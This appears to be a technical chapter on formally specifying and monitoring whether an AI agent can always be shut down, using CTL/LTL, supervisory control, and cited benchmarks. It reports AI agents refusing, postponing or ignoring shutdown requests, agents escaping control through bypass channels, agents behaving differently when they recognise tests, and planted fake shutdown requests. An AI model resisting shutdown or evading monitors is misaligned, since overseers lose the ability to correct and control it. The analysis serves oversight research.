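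An algorithm computes the supervisor from a model of the system:

1. Delete every state from which no path leads to a marked state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

The supervisor then disables every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one. It is the least restrictive supervisor that keeps the system nonblocking. If the algorithm deletes the initial state, no supervisor can keep the system nonblocking.

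In the bypass model, the algorithm first deletes the bypassed state. If the agent can escape only through a network gateway that the supervisor operates, the escape is controllable. The supervisor blocks it, and the result is the intact model. If the agent can escape through a channel that nobody can close, the escape is uncontrollable, and the algorithm also deletes the working state. Because the working state is the initial state, the designers then have to change the system itself. When the agent gets a new tool, they can add its transitions to the model and run the algorithm again.

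The designer should classify the human's press of the stop button as uncontrollable. Otherwise, a supervisor that must also protect a database might disable the button during every migration. The system would remain nonblocking because the button works again afterwards, but availability would fail during each migration.

A nonblocking system may still depend on the agent's cooperation. The algorithm doesn't change the model in which the agent can decline, because every state in it already has a path to off. To obtain control, the designer has to add a rule against declining that the supervisor can enforce.

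Supervisors can also interfere with one another. The privacy filter and the database guard each leave the system nonblocking alone, but together they block shutdown completely. Control engineers call such supervisors *conflicting*, and detecting the conflict requires checking AG EF off on the combined system.

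## Testing and monitoring an agent that is already running

An agent built on a language model has no ready list of its states and transitions, so overseers usually cannot check the formula AG EF off exhaustively. They can instead observe one run, collect many runs, or save the agent's state partway through a run and restart it from there. How much these observations prove depends on the formula being checked.

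### What the beginning of a run can settle

Temporal formulas describe infinite runs, but an observer has only ever seen a finite beginning. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a beginning *definitive* for a property if every infinite continuation of it has the property. They apply this idea to LTL<sub>3</sub>, a version of LTL for monitoring that has three verdicts:

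- *true*, if every continuation satisfies the formula
- *false*, if no continuation satisfies it
- *?*, in all other cases.

The verdict on F off becomes true as soon as the agent is off. The verdict on G(press → F<sub>≤10</sub> off) becomes false if the agent is still on ten steps after a press. It never becomes true, even after a shutdown, because a true verdict in LTL<sub>3</sub> requires every continuation to satisfy the formula, and in some continuations the agent turns back on and ignores a press. Without the deadline, the verdict is always "?", because no finite beginning can violate the formula and an agent that has obeyed so far may ignore the next press.

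*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) traces *monitorability* to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. A formula is monitorable if, whatever an observer has seen so far, some finite extension would settle whether the formula holds, regardless of what happens afterward. G(press → F off) is not monitorable, but the version with a deadline is, so a requirement meant for monitoring obedience should include a deadline.

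A monitor can check such a formula by rewriting it after every step into the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy. After a press, for example, the agent has to be off within ten steps, then nine, then eight. If the count runs out while the agent is still on, the formula reduces to "false" and the monitor raises the alarm. Amjad and colleagues prove that this technique's verdicts are correct, and that it finds every verdict available if the monitor can simplify formulas well enough.

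### What observed runs show about the system

A verdict on one run does not by itself establish a verdict on the system. The entries in the table below follow from the definitions and are not taken from a published source. They assume that the observer knows nothing about the system beyond what the runs show.

| Requirement on the system | One run | Many runs | Runs restarted from a saved state |
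|---|---|---|---|
| G(press → F<sub>≤k</sub> off) | can refute, cannot confirm | can refute, cannot confirm | can refute, cannot confirm, but testers choose when to press |
| EF off | can confirm, cannot refute | can confirm, cannot refute | can confirm, cannot refute, also for the saved state |
| AG EF off | neither | neither | neither, but can confirm EF off for the saved state |
| "Same fault, same decision" | neither | two runs can refute, none can confirm | two runs can refute, none can confirm |

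The entries for AG EF off hold however many runs the observer collects. If the agent is still on at some point in a finite set of observations, even one that includes restarts, the observations fit both a system that satisfies AG EF off and one that violates it. The first has an unobserved transition to off from every state, while the second has an unobserved transition to a state from which off is unreachable.

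Even a complete set of separate runs would not distinguish the intact model from the hidden-bypass model, since both have the same traces. But if testers save the agent's state, restart it from there a hundred times, press the button each time and never get a shutdown, they have good reason to suspect that the agent has escaped.

Partial knowledge of the system can turn such evidence into proof. *Gray-box monitoring* combines observation with a model of the system to handle formulas that observation alone cannot settle. If engineers have a reliable model of the controller around the agent, and the model has no path from "bypassed" to "off", a single run that contains "bypassed" refutes AG EF off.

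Some other branching-time requirements can be checked using several runs, without a model. For example, "either the agent can never send email or it can never delete files" is a claim about the tree of possible futures. One run in which the agent sends an email and another in which it deletes a file together refute the claim, though neither run does so alone. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) shows which additional branching-time formulas become monitorable when a monitor can combine information across repeated runs. For monitors that see only one run, *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, 2019) shows exactly which formulas of a very expressive logic are monitorable under various guarantees, and compares the results for linear and branching time.

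The last row of the table concerns a HyperLTL formula with only ∀ quantifiers. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) calls a formula *alternation-free* if its quantifiers are all ∀ or all ∃. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives algorithms for monitoring HyperLTL formulas on runs that arrive in parallel or one after another. The formula for the comparison with an honest run has ∀ followed by ∃ and is harder to monitor. *Monitoring hyperproperties with circuits* (2022) leaves formulas with alternating quantifiers to future work, although it describes the hyperproperties that need them as more interesting.

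Restarting the agent poses a particular problem when testing "same fault, same decision". Testers can restore the agent to the moment after a fault and have it send a different report, but they cannot make the operator forget the previous one. They need a new operator for each restart, and two operators may decide differently for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Vardi's objection

Engineers often prove what they can about a system and simulate the rest, which is called semi-formal verification. Vardi argues that branching time is fundamentally unsuited to it. A simulator produces runs one at a time. An engineer can test an LTL formula on those runs and prove the same formula on a model. But AG EF off has no truth value on a single run, so a simulation does not test it.

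*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows both the strength of the linear approach and this limit. It describes a tool that records one run of an AI agent, turns it into a model with exactly one path, and checks LTL formulas on it with a model checker. The tool also records relevant facts about the agent's environment at each step, because temporary violations may not appear in textual logs or the final state. In the paper's example, an agent calls a script that secretly creates an unauthorised directory, and a later step deletes it. The final state would also show no violation if an agent disconnected its stop button at midnight and reconnected it at six.

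Such a model has only one path, so E and A would mean the same thing in AG EF off. The formula would then require the recorded run to reach off, and the intact model would fail whenever nobody pressed the button.

Vardi's objection therefore holds for AG EF off, but not for all of CTL. AG(press → AF<sub>≤k</sub> off) uses only the path quantifier A, so one bad run refutes it. The objection also matters less if engineers adopt the restatement that treats the stop command as an input, because they can test that version run by run once it has a deadline.

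### SENTINEL and the missing branch

One response to the objection is to build part of the tree from sampled runs. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated household robots that language models control. Each model attempts each task five times. SENTINEL combines the recorded runs into a finite tree by merging their shared beginnings, then evaluates CTL formulas on it. One rule forbids bringing a lit candle within half a metre of anything flammable. GPT-5.5 did best, completing the task without breaking a rule in 51.7% of its runs.

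SENTINEL is good at finding violations. Any violation in the tree occurred in the simulator, and the tool can return the path that led to it. A language model that Zhan and colleagues used as a judge for comparison missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. But they state that SENTINEL gives no formal guarantee, because it can miss violations that do not appear in the samples.

SENTINEL's checker uses only the quantifier A. For rules such as "once the stove is on, it is eventually off", checking each run separately in LTL would give the same answers. The tree mainly saves time, because the checker doesn't have to repeat work for runs with a common beginning. For 100 runs, the CTL check took 0.8 seconds and the LTL check took 18 seconds.

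Adding E to evaluate AG EF off on a sampled tree would produce errors in both directions. Suppose testers record five runs of the intact model and nobody presses the button. The tree contains no off state, so AG EF off fails on the tree, although it holds in the model, where the button can be pressed.

The opposite error, where the property holds on the tree but fails in the model, is more dangerous. Suppose the agent in the bypass model escapes with probability 0.001 per step, and testers record five runs in which it works for 20 steps before someone presses the button. The probability that none of the runs contains an escape is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. In that case, every path in the tree ends in off, so AG EF off holds on the tree even though it fails in the model.

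Merging can also hide an escape that did occur. In the hidden-bypass model, a run that escaped at the second step and a run that did not both begin "working, working". A tool that merges them by label gets a single state with a path to off, even though the escaped run has no such path. The tool is then checking something close to the prefix-extension condition instead of AG EF off.

Recordings that end too early cause a smaller problem. SENTINEL counts AF as false if a run ends before the required event, whereas LTL<sub>3</sub> would give "?". If the recording stops one step after a press, the tool reports a violation even though the agent may have been about to comply. A deadline also solves this problem if testers keep recording until it passes.

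### ShutdownMod: pressing at a chosen point

Passive recordings usually lack the branch in which someone requests a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues sample that branch by inserting a shutdown request into a recorded run. The model under test can stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the request's digital signature checked. In the benchmark tests, it can reply once, or twice if it asks for the check.

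They used 50 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' work with coding agents. They tested seven models on each, with six requests at ten points:

- a plain order to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production incident that requires the agent's resources
- a scheduled shutdown
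- the cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget.

The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model postponed, refused or tried to continue. The last two columns come from separate tests on Terminal-Bench 2 without signatures. In the final column, someone had planted the request in a file or query result that the agent read, so the agent should not have obeyed it.

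| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2, no signatures | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
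| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

The rates understate how often an agent failed to stop, because Biyani and colleagues put empty and malformed replies in a separate category. If the agent were required to be off by the last permitted reply, such replies would also be violations, and the failure rates would be 3.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 3.3% in SWE-chat. Fable 5, for instance, never refused, postponed or continued on Terminal-Bench 2, but stopped in only 93.9% of the tests.

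Non-compliance also varied widely between situations, which averages don't show. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain orders to stop in SWE-chat, and with 27.5% of requests about a production incident on Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance across all models rose from 0.3% near the start of a task to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked around the middle, and in SWE-chat it hardly changed. Non-compliance was lowest in all three sets when the task was cancelled.

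A separate model classified the reasons that agents gave. These are stated reasons and may not be the real ones.

| Stated reason, % of non-compliant responses | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
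| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| None given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Some agents treated the token warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Doubting whether a request was genuine is more reasonable, but the signature check did not always resolve that doubt. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after a check had confirmed the signature. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents issued the next command for their task, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

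The tests with planted requests concern a different requirement, ¬off W press, which says that the system is not off before someone presses. Here "press" means a command from an authorised operator. A model that obeys every message telling it to stop satisfies the response formula but violates this requirement, because strangers can switch it off. Gemini did well on the response formula and badly on the tests with planted requests, while Qwen did the reverse. Specifications should therefore include both requirements.

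### What a restarted recording tests

ShutdownMod picks a state in the tree of possible futures, takes the branch where the human presses the button, and follows it for a step or two. A stop is evidence that this branch leads to off. A refusal violates a response requirement with a very short deadline, but it shows that a particular agent fails the requirement only if that agent could have reached that state. On the benchmarks, each model continued from its own recordings. In SWE-chat, all seven models continued from the same developer sessions, which another model may have produced, so the tested model might never have reached some of these states.

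The restart is also approximate, because for SWE-chat Biyani and colleagues restored a recorded version of the code rather than the exact files at the moment of the cut. In these tests, "off" means the model chose to stop. Nobody checked that a process ended and stayed ended.

The method delivers every shutdown request, so it cannot detect an agent that prevents requests. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would count as fully compliant. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it. They tested only software work and only goals given in the agents' instructions. An agent that acquired harmful goals in training might resist shutdown more.

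### What 300 obeyed requests prove

Suppose testers send 300 independent requests and the agent obeys all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup>, or about 0.0099, so the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At this confidence level, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million obeyed requests.

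The bound holds only if the tests are independent. In the tests without signatures, Grok 4.6 stopped in all 300 cases on SWE-bench Verified, but these came from only 50 tasks with six requests each. If the responses within a task always agreed, the result would amount to 50 independent tests, and the bound would be about 5.8%. Biyani and colleagues resample whole tasks and get an interval of 0% to 0% for this result, but warn that such an interval does not show that the risk is zero.

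The bound also applies only to the distribution of situations the testers sampled from. On Terminal-Bench 2, with the same six requests and again without signatures, Grok failed to comply in 22 of 300 cases, a result that no amount of more testing on SWE-bench Verified would have predicted.

Testers can also miss rare situations within that distribution. Suppose the agent never obeys in 0.1% of the situations from which tests are drawn and always obeys in the rest. The chance that 300 tests include none of the situations where it disobeys is 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 74%. The formula AG(press → AF<sub>≤k</sub> off) requires the agent to obey in every reachable state, however rare. If the agent can steer itself into states where it disobeys, their frequency in the tests is weak evidence of how often they will occur in use.

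### Agents that recognise tests

The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as in real use, but a model that detects a test may comply more often than usual. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation, to find out how recognisable their tests were.

| Transcripts | Average score before the request | Average score with the request and response |
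|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

In a separate collection, transcripts of real use averaged 0.807 and transcripts of evaluations averaged 0.966. The tests built from developer sessions therefore looked about as real to these judges as actual use, while the benchmark tests were recognisable as evaluations. Requests late in a SWE-chat session were less recognisable as tests than early ones, perhaps because the judges had seen more real work by then.

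The scores do not show what the tested agents noticed or whether it changed their behaviour. The non-compliance rate in SWE-chat was between those on the two benchmarks, and the three sets differ in tasks, interfaces and scoring.

If an agent obeys only shutdown requests that look like tests, then 300 obeyed tests bound the failure rate only for requests that look like tests. Testers also need to check that the agent responds the same way whether or not a request is a test, which means comparing different runs. Because language models choose their replies partly at random, testers would have to compare how often the agent obeys in each case instead of comparing single pairs of runs, and this requires data from real shutdown requests.

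Overseers can get these figures by pressing the real button at random times during normal work and restarting the agent afterwards. Such drills sample the situations that occur in use and are identical to other stops until the agent is off. Drills waste some work, however, and an agent that knows about them may comply only because it expects to be restarted, so some of the shutdowns should be permanent.

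## Which specifications people write correctly

The easiest mistake with AG EF off is to leave out the AG. A writer starts from "it is always possible to shut the agent down", translates "possible" as EF, and writes EF off without translating "always". This formula requires only that the system can reach off from its starting state, so it holds in the bypass model, where AG EF off fails. Specifications for AI agents do contain this mistake. One requires in words that a reply to the user always be possible, but its formula is only EF reply. A system can satisfy EF reply even if its first action may leave it stuck for ever.

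Adding AF to EF off does not repair the formula, because AF EF off ("on every path there comes a point from which off is reachable") is equivalent to EF off, although it looks stronger. If off is reachable from the start, every path meets the condition at its first state. If off is reachable from some later point, it is also reachable from the start.

### Misreading CTL

Vardi considers CTL unintuitive and hard to use. For example, changing the order of its operators can change what a formula means. AX AF off means that whatever the next step is, the system will eventually be off. AF AX off means that every path reaches a point at which the system is certain to be off at the next step. The order makes no difference in LTL, where XF off and FX off both mean that the system is off at some step after the first.

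Few people would see from the formulas alone that AX AF off and AF AX off differ. The dormant agent from the earlier comparison of CTL and LTL, which is always off except for one possible update, satisfies only AX AF off. That formula holds because every run is off at some step after the first. AF AX off fails because an agent that stays dormant could always wake at the next step, so it is never certain to be off next.

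The letters also cause confusion. In Computer Things, Hillel Wayne writes A for "always" and E for "eventually", but in CTL A means "on all paths" and E means "on some path". A reader used to CTL could easily mistake his A(E(off)), which means GF off ("off occurs again and again"), for AG EF off. He writes the intended requirement as A(P(off)), with P for "possible". This is easier to read than AG EF off because possibility has its own symbol.

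Wayne's main tools, Alloy and TLA+, do not directly support possibility properties. He suspects that he is not used to noticing these properties in systems because his tools cannot check them. If that is common, the scarcity of such formulas in published specifications is poor evidence that people rarely need them.

For simple cases he uses the same workaround as Lamport, which is to try to prove that the event never happens. This has misled him, because the proof fails if even one starting state leads to the event. Suppose an agent can start with its stop button connected or disconnected. The tool finds a run from the connected start that reaches the off state, so the engineer concludes that shutdown is possible, although it is impossible when the button starts disconnected. Running the test separately for each starting state avoids this mistake.

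Some fields have a name for the requirement that a goal always stays reachable, so people can request it without having to choose the operators or their order. People who model business processes call it the "option to complete", which means that a case can still be finished from every state it can reach. The formula is AG EF done, where "done" marks the finished state. Control engineers call a system with the same property nonblocking.

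### Misreading LTL

LTL has fewer operators to combine, but people misread it too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on using LTL to plan robot movements. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They first collected questions and wrong answers from 90 students in a course on applied logic, then tested three more groups. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas. The students answered questions about a panel of coloured lights or, in the last group, a robotic locomotive. The researchers who took part, mostly from formal methods, answered a random selection of the questions about lights. The table gives the share of wrong translations.

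| Group | LTL to English | English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas, which a new specification requires, was harder than reading them in every group. The figures probably overstate the confusion about LTL a little, because some answers were correct under another reasonable reading of the English. For example, some participants took "Blue will turn on" to require a change from off to on, while the expected answer also allowed the light to be on already. Leaving out these 18 answers lowers the error rate for the 57 students from 47% to about 41%. A tool that checked the meaning of formulas might also have caught some mistakes, since participants could check only the syntax.

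The most common mistake in writing formulas was omitting a G, which happened in at least one answer to every question. In a shutdown requirement, this mistake turns G(press → F off) into press → F off, which applies only to a press at the first step. All the small models start in the working state with no press, so they satisfy the shorter formula. This includes the declining model, whose agent can ignore every command.

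Some participants also mistakenly assumed that the part after an arrow applies to the next step, but it applies to the same step as the part before. G(press → off) therefore requires the system to be off in the same step as the press. The intact model fails this formula because it shuts down one step after the press.

Participants also often forgot that the "until" formula p U q requires q to happen eventually, and read it as allowing p to continue for ever. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who explained their reasoning made this mistake when translating formulas into English, as did two of the researchers. The mistake would matter for the requirement that a system not switch off before someone presses the button. The correct formula, ¬off W press, allows for the possibility that nobody ever presses it. With U in place of W, the formula also requires someone to press the button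 eventually, so the intact model fails it.

F(G(Red)) allows the light to flicker as long as it eventually stays on, but a few participants thought it requires the light to stay on from the first time it comes on. Similarly, G(press → FG off) allows a system to shut down, restart and shut down again any finite number of times after a press. Someone who wants the first shutdown to be permanent has to add G(off → G off), or a version that permits a human to restart the system.

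A common answer that combined too many operators was G(Red) U (not Red), roughly "red is always on until it is off". Under the usual definition of U, this formula is true if the light is off at the first step, because (not Red) then holds immediately and G(Red) need not hold at all. If the light starts on, the formula is false. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, which shows that even specialists can miss the case where the light starts off.

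More readable operator names do not always help. The students used Electrum, a version of the modelling language Alloy, in which the operator X was called "after". This misled some of them, so the researchers renamed it "next_state" for the last group, whose answers seemed to improve. A designer who invents a keyword for "always possible" should test it on users in the same way.

The study did not test CTL, so it cannot show whether people use LTL or CTL more accurately. It also presented only English sentences that LTL can express, so it does not show whether participants would recognise that "humans can always shut the system down" has no LTL translation. Participants answered seven times that a sentence had no LTL translation, and they were wrong each time.

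### CaMeLoT's formulas for agents' plans

Tools now exist for checking AI agents' plans against CTL formulas. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against instructions hidden in data an agent reads. In CaMeL, a trusted language model writes the agent's plan as a short program. CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite model and checks CTL formulas on it with the model checker nuXmv before the agent calls any tool. If a formula fails, the language model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the plan.

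Nikolaou and colleagues remark that a linear logic would have been enough for the examples in their paper. This is true of their seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. Each rule uses only the quantifier A, and removing it gives an equivalent LTL formula. For instance, the rule that a newly created incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated becomes G(create → F(resolve ∨ escalate)).

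It is not true of another example in the paper. A user asks an agent to check the transaction history of a bank account and then, if something looks suspicious, to update the password. CaMeLoT translates this as

**AG(check → EF update)**,

which means that after a check, updating the password remains possible. LTL cannot express this, for the same reason that it cannot express AG EF off: removing a plan's update branch can make the formula false.

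The formula is also weaker than what the user asked for. CaMeLoT's model leaves out the conditions of a program's branches and treats each branch as a free choice. A plan that updates the password only when nothing looks suspicious still passes, because one branch of the model contains the update. A better translation is G(suspicious → F update), which follows Lamport's advice to say what must happen in response to an event. LTL can express this, but CaMeLoT cannot check it because its model has no label "suspicious".

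Leaving out the conditions also affects how far a successful check can be trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues say that their treatment of loops may block some safe plans but does not hide potential violations. This is correct for formulas that use only A, since they stay true when behaviour is removed, but a check of a formula with E can succeed because of a run that the plan can never take. For example, a plan that shuts down only if a message equals both "stop" and "continue" will never shut down. The model still includes the shutdown branch, so AG(message → EF off) holds in the model.

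The formulas in the seven rules can require more or less than their descriptions. One rule is described as "Confirm host before isolation", where isolating a host means cutting a computer off from the network. Its formula, A[¬isolate U confirm], also requires the agent to confirm the host eventually, so an agent that correctly dismisses a false alarm without confirming or isolating anything breaks the rule. CaMeLoT's language for requirements also has the form AG(isolate → confirmed), where "confirmed" means the confirmation has already happened. This form restricts only the order, as the description does.

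A second rule, "Isolation must occur", has the formula AF isolate. Any plan that isolates the computer only if the evidence supports doing so violates this formula. The rule is like requiring AF off for an agent that its overseers may want to leave running.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the rules on one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, one for each rule. CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and rejected all seven variants. But the safe plan always confirms the host and isolates it, so this test could not show that the two rules about these steps are too strict. Testing a second safe plan, for a false alarm, would have shown this.

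The paper opens with the policy that an incident ticket must exist at every step and that someone must resolve or escalate it before the agent finishes. It first translates this policy as "always, if a ticket is open, it is eventually closed". A plan that never opens a ticket satisfies this translation, just as a system without a working button satisfies G(press → F off). One of the seven rules partly fixes this by requiring a ticket before serious actions such as isolating a computer.

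### Formulas written by language models

Engineers may soon leave most of this translation to language models. Nikolaou and colleagues asked four models to write CTL formulas for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They counted a formula as valid if its syntax was correct and it used only names from a given vocabulary.

| Model | Tasks with only valid formulas | Valid formulas |
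|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12 of 97 | 182 of 655 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79 of 97 | 574 of 612 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 of 97 | 493 of 494 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 of 97 | 551 of 554 |

The two Claude models made almost no formal mistakes, and GPT-4.1 nano's mistakes were mostly invented names. But this test does not measure whether a formula expresses the task, so EF off would count as valid even if the user meant AG EF off.

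In CaMeLoT, the language model chooses from ten forms of requirement, such as "b is allowed only after a" or "after a, b remains possible", and fills in the names of the actions. Ordinary code then rejects unknown names and produces the CTL formula. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all 182 formulas were valid. The model therefore cannot leave out an AG within a form, but it can still choose the wrong form. Two of the ten forms use E, namely EF a ("some execution reaches a") and AG(a → EF b). A model that chooses EF a for "it must always be possible to stop the agent" makes the same mistake as a person who writes EF off.

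Two further tests come closer to measuring whether a specification has the right meaning. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to identify which actions with lasting effects each of 97 tasks required. It found exactly the right set for 87.6% of all the tasks and 75% of the banking tasks. If the set is wrong, the resulting specification is wrong too, whatever operators it contains.

In the second test, the formulas produced by the whole process were equivalent to handwritten ones in all 20 cases, including four of EF a and two of AG(a → EF b). In each case, the formula also accepted a correct plan and rejected a faulty one. This is good evidence that the process can reproduce its designers' formulas, but weaker evidence that those formulas are right, because the designers also chose the forms, and their formula for the password task misses part of the user's request.

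*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, identifies specification as the main bottleneck in verifying agents. On one benchmark it covers, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. PDDL describes the available actions and their effects, so these figures may not carry over to temporal logic. The survey also gives seven of its nine principal findings its lowest certainty rating. Still, the results illustrate the same gap between formulas that a tool accepts and formulas that mean what the user wanted.

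The survey's definitions allow safety properties in CTL, but a plan satisfies a property if its single finite trace does. A plan would therefore fail a possibility property such as AG EF off merely because nobody switched the system off, as happens with Fu and colleagues' models of single recorded runs.

### Testing a formula before relying on it

Before writing a formula, a specification's author should state which reading it is meant to express (obedience, availability, reachability, control, independence or upkeep) and define what counts as a press and as off. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether AG EF off is a mistake. It correctly expresses reachability but is too weak to express control, because the declining model satisfies it.

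The next step is to try the formula on a small model that meets the requirement and another that does not. A study by Greenman and colleagues offers some support for this. Eight answers wrongly described a formula as making a light blink forever, and the researchers suspect that asking for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it might have prevented the mistake. Participants also seem to have found it easier to judge whether a given trace satisfies a formula than to write formulas. The 57 students made 513 such judgements, of which 64, about 12%, showed a misconception. The comparison is rough because students can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck.

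The table shows this test applied to correct formulas and to versions with likely mistakes. The suitable model is always the intact one. The faulty model is the declining model for obedience and the bypass model for reachability. For "not off before a press", the faulty model is a system that can switch itself off without a command. The label "press" again marks only commands that take effect.

| Intended requirement | Formula | Suitable model | Faulty model |
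|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | G(press → F off) | holds | fails |
| | press → F off | holds | holds |
| | (G press) → F off | holds | holds |
| | G(press → off) | fails | fails |
| | G(press ∧ F off) | fails | fails |
| Reachability | AG EF off | holds | fails |
| | EF off | holds | holds |
| | AG(press → EF off) | holds | holds |
| | EF AG off | holds | holds |
| | AF off | fails | fails |
| Not off before a press | ¬off W press | holds | fails |
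| | ¬off U press | fails | fails |

Every mistaken formula in the table gives the wrong answer on at least one of its two models. The mistaken formula in the third row lacks a pair of brackets, so most tools read G press → F off as "if someone presses at every step, the system is eventually off", which is true of any system where nobody presses at the first step.

A single pair of models will not reveal every error in a specification. G(press → X off) gives the right results in the table, but it would reject a system that takes two steps to shut down safely. The author should therefore add a model for each kind of acceptable behaviour, including slow shutdowns and runs in which nobody presses, and a faulty model for each failure that the chosen reading is meant to exclude. For control, the faulty models include an agent that can decline and a system that only the agent can switch off.

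When the formula holds on the real system, the author still has to check for *vacuous truth*, where the important part of the formula has no effect on the result. A simple test is to replace that part with something stronger and see whether the formula still holds. In G(press → F off), replacing "F off" with "false" gives G ¬press. If this also holds, the system passed because no press can occur. In AG EF off, replacing "EF off" with "off" gives AG off. If this holds, the system passed because it never starts work.

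A faulty assumption can also make a formula vacuously true. If the fairness conditions contradict one another, no run is fair, and a checker restricted to fair runs reports that every formula beginning with A holds, including AG EF off, and that every formula beginning with E fails. EF off is too weak to serve as the requirement, but checking it alongside AG EF off can reveal this problem. If AG EF off holds and EF off fails, the model has no fair runs.

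A specification can be vacuously true without being faulty. For example, G(broken → F repaired) holds vacuously if the stop button can never break, which is better than having a button that breaks and needs repair. The author then has to confirm that the real button cannot break and that the modeller did not leave breakages out.
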